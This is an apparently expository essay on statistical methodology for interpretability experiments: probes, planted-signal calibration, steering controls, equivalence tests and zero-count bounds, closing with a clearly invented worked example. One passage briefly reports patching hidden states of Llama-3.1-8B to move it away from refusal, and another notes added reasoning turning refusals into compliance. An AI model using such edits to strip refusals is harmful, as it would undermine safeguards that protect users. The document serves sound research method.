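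Han and colleagues used planted signals to study when a model has settled on an answer. Their models wrote out their reasoning on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. At the token just before a model first named a wrong candidate, the researchers trained one small probe to predict that candidate and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, on 353 puzzles it went on to solve, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance, a difference below their threshold of three standard errors.

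To test whether the second probe could have detected the final answer, the researchers added the correct candidate's vector to each hidden state at three strengths and retrained the probe.

| Planted strength | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.0% |
| 0.03 | 24.9% | 21.7% |
| 0.1 | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.7% |
| Chance | 18.6% | 19.2% |

With 353 puzzles, a probe needs an accuracy of about 24.8% to pass the threshold. In Qwen, the probe barely passes at a signal strength of 0.03, with an accuracy of 24.9%. If that is the true accuracy, the test would detect a signal of this strength only about half the time. At a strength of 0.1, it would detect the signal more than 99% of the time in Qwen and almost 90% of the time in Llama. The planting therefore supports a bound near 0.1, not 0.03.

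Han and colleagues point out that in Qwen, the score without planting exceeds chance by a smaller margin than the score at the smallest planting strength. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the planted states still contain any natural signal. In Llama, the smallest planted signal gave a lower score than no planting, so differences of two or three points are within the noise. Planting into shuffled states would give a cleaner calibration because shuffling removes the natural signal.

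The bound also covers only signals along the planted direction, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, and the model may encode its answer differently. The bound does not carry over to other tasks either. On a set of logic problems, the same probe could not detect a signal planted at strength 0.1. When Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions, a different type of probe was far better at reading the final answer than at reading the option the model was about to mention.

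In another test, Han and colleagues didn't look at the natural result until the probe had found the planted signal. The first version of the test failed this check, so they recorded it as uninformative and redesigned the planted signal once. Checking the planted signal first protects against accepting an insensitive test because its null result is convenient.

Planting a known signal can also show that a null result is weak evidence of absence. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reran a whole analysis of training checkpoints with a known signal planted at several strengths. Detection became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real measurements, so the paper makes no claim about weaker signals.

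### Varying the edit

Han and colleagues also steered the model along the direction their probe was most sensitive to. As a check, they steered it towards a different candidate at the point where it writes its answer, and the answer changed in none of 400 cases. The code had some effect, because steering before a wrong candidate changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. But an edit that can't change the answer even at the point where the model writes it can't show whether earlier states influence the answer, so they judged the experiment uninterpretable.

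When an edit fails, an obvious next step is to try it at other layers. Reblitz-Richardson patched states in Llama-3.1-8B to remove harmful content and measured the movement away from refusal. The effects at layers 8, 12 and 14 were −0.12, −0.11 and −0.20, but only −0.014 at layer 16. Apparently, whether the model would refuse was already settled by then. Patching only layer 16 would have missed the clear effect at layer 14.

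A larger edit does not always make a test more sensitive. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), a strong edit could make the model favour one answer letter regardless of which choice it stood for. Researchers often balance their prompts so that each letter stands for each choice equally often. The effects on the choices then cancel, producing what the paper calls a "fake null".

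Gao, Peng and colleagues found a related problem when they changed only the answer format (*What Does Activation Steering Control?*, 2026). They built steering vectors from questions in which A, B and C stood for taboo, normal and expected behaviour. With the original letters, the vectors shifted the model's preference towards the intended label by 4.63 on the logarithmic scale. After one reassignment of the letters, the shift towards the intended label was only 0.02, but the shift towards that label's old letter was still 3.19. Measuring only the shift towards the intended label would have made a strong edit seem to have almost no effect.

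Trying many variants raises the risk of a false positive, so the best-performing variant needs its own control. Eftekharizadeh tested a direction meant to represent which answer a misleading hint had named. The direction had a clearly larger effect than random directions with a similar distribution. But in the same model, directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect, so most of it had little to do with the hint's content.

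Scrambled controls can also be too strict. Luo and colleagues made control directions by randomly flipping the signs of the differences used to build their steering vector. A quarter of these controls had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the steering vector, and all four that had a larger effect than it were above 0.8. A steering vector may fail to beat such controls because they contain much of the same signal. Reporting the cosine similarity between each control and the steering vector lets readers check for this.

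### More capable readers

If the edits still do nothing, the next step is to test whether any reader can recover the feature. Han and colleagues trained four readers of increasing capacity, the largest a network with 6.3 million weights, to predict the final answer from states before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 30.0% to 95.9%, but accuracy on new examples stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, around the chance level of 17.6%, so the extra capacity went into memorisation. Planting a signal for the largest network as well would show whether it can find one with this amount of data.

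A probe's failure can be evidence that information is absent only if the probe has also learned something in training. In a follow-up experiment, only 2 of 12 probes for the next candidate lowered their training loss. Han and colleagues ended that part of the experiment without calculating any accuracies, and they attribute the failure to the probes or their training, not to missing information.

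A trained receiving prompt adds a different kind of decoder, the model's own later layers, working in the most helpful context that training can find. In *Future Lens*, such a prompt succeeded where fixed ones failed. This test needs a second prompt, trained on shuffled states, as a control. Both prompts should have the same length, training data and number of training steps, and the researcher should compare them on the same test examples.

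*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) includes a simpler control of this kind. It decoded hidden states from tokens where a model had written only filler, such as dots, and gave the decoded words to a second model that had to find the answer. The second model's first guess was right 74.6% of the time. When it was given the decoded words from another example, it was right 0.6% of the time, so it could not have been guessing from the task alone. This control doesn't retrain the second model, which is acceptable here because that model had not learned to rely on the decoded words.

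*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), the study of invented people that Karvonen and colleagues built on, shows why a trained reader needs such a control. One model had learned biographies with shuffled facts. A trained describer that received this model's hidden states named the country from the original biography 94% of the time, which could not have come from the facts the model had learned.

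### From a null result to a bound

A result that does not differ significantly from zero may come from a small effect or a small experiment. An equivalence test can distinguish the two. The researcher chooses a margin $\Delta$, the smallest effect that would matter, before seeing the data, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) advises. One test checks whether the data rule out effects of $\Delta$ or more, and another checks whether they rule out effects of $-\Delta$ or less. If both ranges are ruled out at the 5% level, the effect counts as negligible. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% in one tail.

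Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and the estimated effect is 1 point. With a standard error of 2, the 90% interval is $1 \pm 1.645\times 2$, or −2.3 to 4.3, which is within the margin, so the effect is negligible by this standard. With a standard error of 4, the interval is −5.6 to 7.6, which extends beyond the margin, so the experiment is inconclusive. The estimate does not differ significantly from zero in either case.

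The standard error also determines how large an effect must be for an experiment to be likely to detect it. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). That is 5.6 points in the first example and 11.2 in the second.

A researcher who did not choose a margin in advance can still report the smallest margin the data would have supported. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds. With them, a researcher can report which effects the data rule out without claiming that the remaining effects are too small to matter.

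*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a bound of this kind. Ferrara altered the hidden states of several open models and asked them whether anything had changed. The models' answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, and the bound on their advantage over chance was 0.15 percentage points. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned for the task got all 200 test cases right. In two of the models, linear probes detected the alteration in 75.0% and 95.8% of cases.

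The bound is so tight partly because some answers never varied. One Qwen model gave the same reply in every trial that could be scored, which makes the AUROC exactly 0.5 with no spread. Yet the model's confidence in that reply distinguished the runs, with an AUROC of 0.647. The bound is sound for the yes-or-no answers but does not apply to everything the model outputs.

Counts of zero need a bound as well. If an edit succeeds with probability $p$, then 100 independent trials all fail with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. The largest $p$ for which this is still at least 5% is

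$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} = 0.0295,$$

so zero successes in 100 trials still allow a success rate of about 3%. For $n$ trials the limit is roughly $3/n$, a shortcut known as the rule of three. It overstates the limit when $n$ is small. Reblitz-Richardson applied it to an experiment in which added reasoning never turned a refusal into compliance in 7 attempts, and got an upper limit of 43%. The exact calculation gives 35%.

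Stronger versions of the added text later changed 6 of 10 refusals. This doesn't contradict the earlier limit, because a limit applies only to the edit tested, which in that case was the weaker text. Trials that share a prompt or a source state provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

Han and colleagues replaced the state just before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. But its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any edit. They decline to conclude that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped state, because they had not set a bound on the effect in advance.

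This restraint seems right, although the data do support an upper bound on the rate. The observed rate of 0.5% is about 2 of the 397 cases, which rules out a true rate above roughly 1.6% if the cases are independent. So this swap rarely changes the answer. But the model could still use the puzzle and the earlier reasoning, so the low rate does not show that the swapped state lacks information about the answer.

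### Reading the results together

In the table below, a plus means a test clearly beat its control. A minus means a null result from a test that had passed its positive control.

| Graft | Learned prompt | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Natural-range edit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + | Encoded, prominent and used at this site |
| − | + | + | + | + | Encoded and used; the fixed receiving prompt hid it |
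| − | + | + | + | − | Encoded but less prominent; no detectable use along the tested direction |
| − | − | + | + | − | Encoded for linear readers; no evidence that the later layers can read it |
| − | − | − | + | − | Encoded nonlinearly; an edit along one direction was a poor test of use |
| − | + | − | − | − | Probably encoded in a form that the later layers can read; check the shuffled-state control again |
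| − | − | − | − | + | Either the readers are too weak or the edit works through a pathway the model does not normally use |
| − | − | − | − | − | Absent for these readers, above the weakest planted signal that they detect |

When the probes succeed and the edit fails, the edit may have used a poor direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions associated with a model's tendency to give up its answer. Removing two directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern suggests that a barely readable direction is a poor basis for an edit. The edit may also have been too weak. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) makes that explanation less likely for its own null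 results by showing that the effect stayed flat across a range of strengths.

### An invented example

All numbers in this example are invented. A language model drafts replies to a shop's customers, and a researcher wants to know whether the model represents that an order was a gift. The researcher examines the hidden state at the last token of the customer's email, at layer 20 of 40. The researcher has 6,000 emails, half of them about gifts, and sets aside 2,000 for testing. The researcher considers effects below 5 percentage points too small to matter.

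The researcher first copies the hidden state into a prompt that asks whether an order was a gift. The answers are right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for states from other emails. With the same code, answers about an email's language are right 98% of the time, so copying the state can transfer at least some information.

Next, the researcher plants a weak gift signal in shuffled states, at a strength that lets a linear probe reach 60%. The graft detects it in 6 of 20 repeated runs, a sensitivity of about 30%. The null result therefore lowers the probability of a signal of that strength from 50% to 42%. The 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from 12% to 54%, so the updated probability could be anywhere from 33% to 48%. Changing the layer and the wording of the receiving prompt makes no difference, so the researcher moves on to the other tests.

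| Test | Result | Control | Difference in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graft | 51% | 50% | 1 (−1.6 to 3.6) |
| Learned prompt | 63% | 51% | 12 (9.4 to 14.6) |
| Linear probe | 66% | 50% | 16 (13.5 to 18.5) |
| Nonlinear probe | 67% | 50% | 17 (14.5 to 19.5) |
| Natural-range edit, share of replies offering a gift receipt | 12.4% | 12.0% | 0.4 (−1.3 to 2.1) |

The interval for the graft's effect lies within 5 points of zero, so the effect is negligible by the standard the researcher set. Yet the probes and the learned prompt show that the states encode whether the order was a gift. The graft gave a precise measurement of how little the later layers responded in that prompt, not of how much information the state contained.

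The edit moved each state along the difference between the average gift and non-gift states, no further than the two naturally differ. A similar edit for angry emails raised the share of replies with an apology by 8 points, so the method can detect effects of roughly the size that matters. The researcher can report that the state encodes the feature less prominently, and that this edit changes the share of replies offering a gift receipt by no more than about 2 points. The model may still use the information from earlier tokens of the email, which the edit didn't change.
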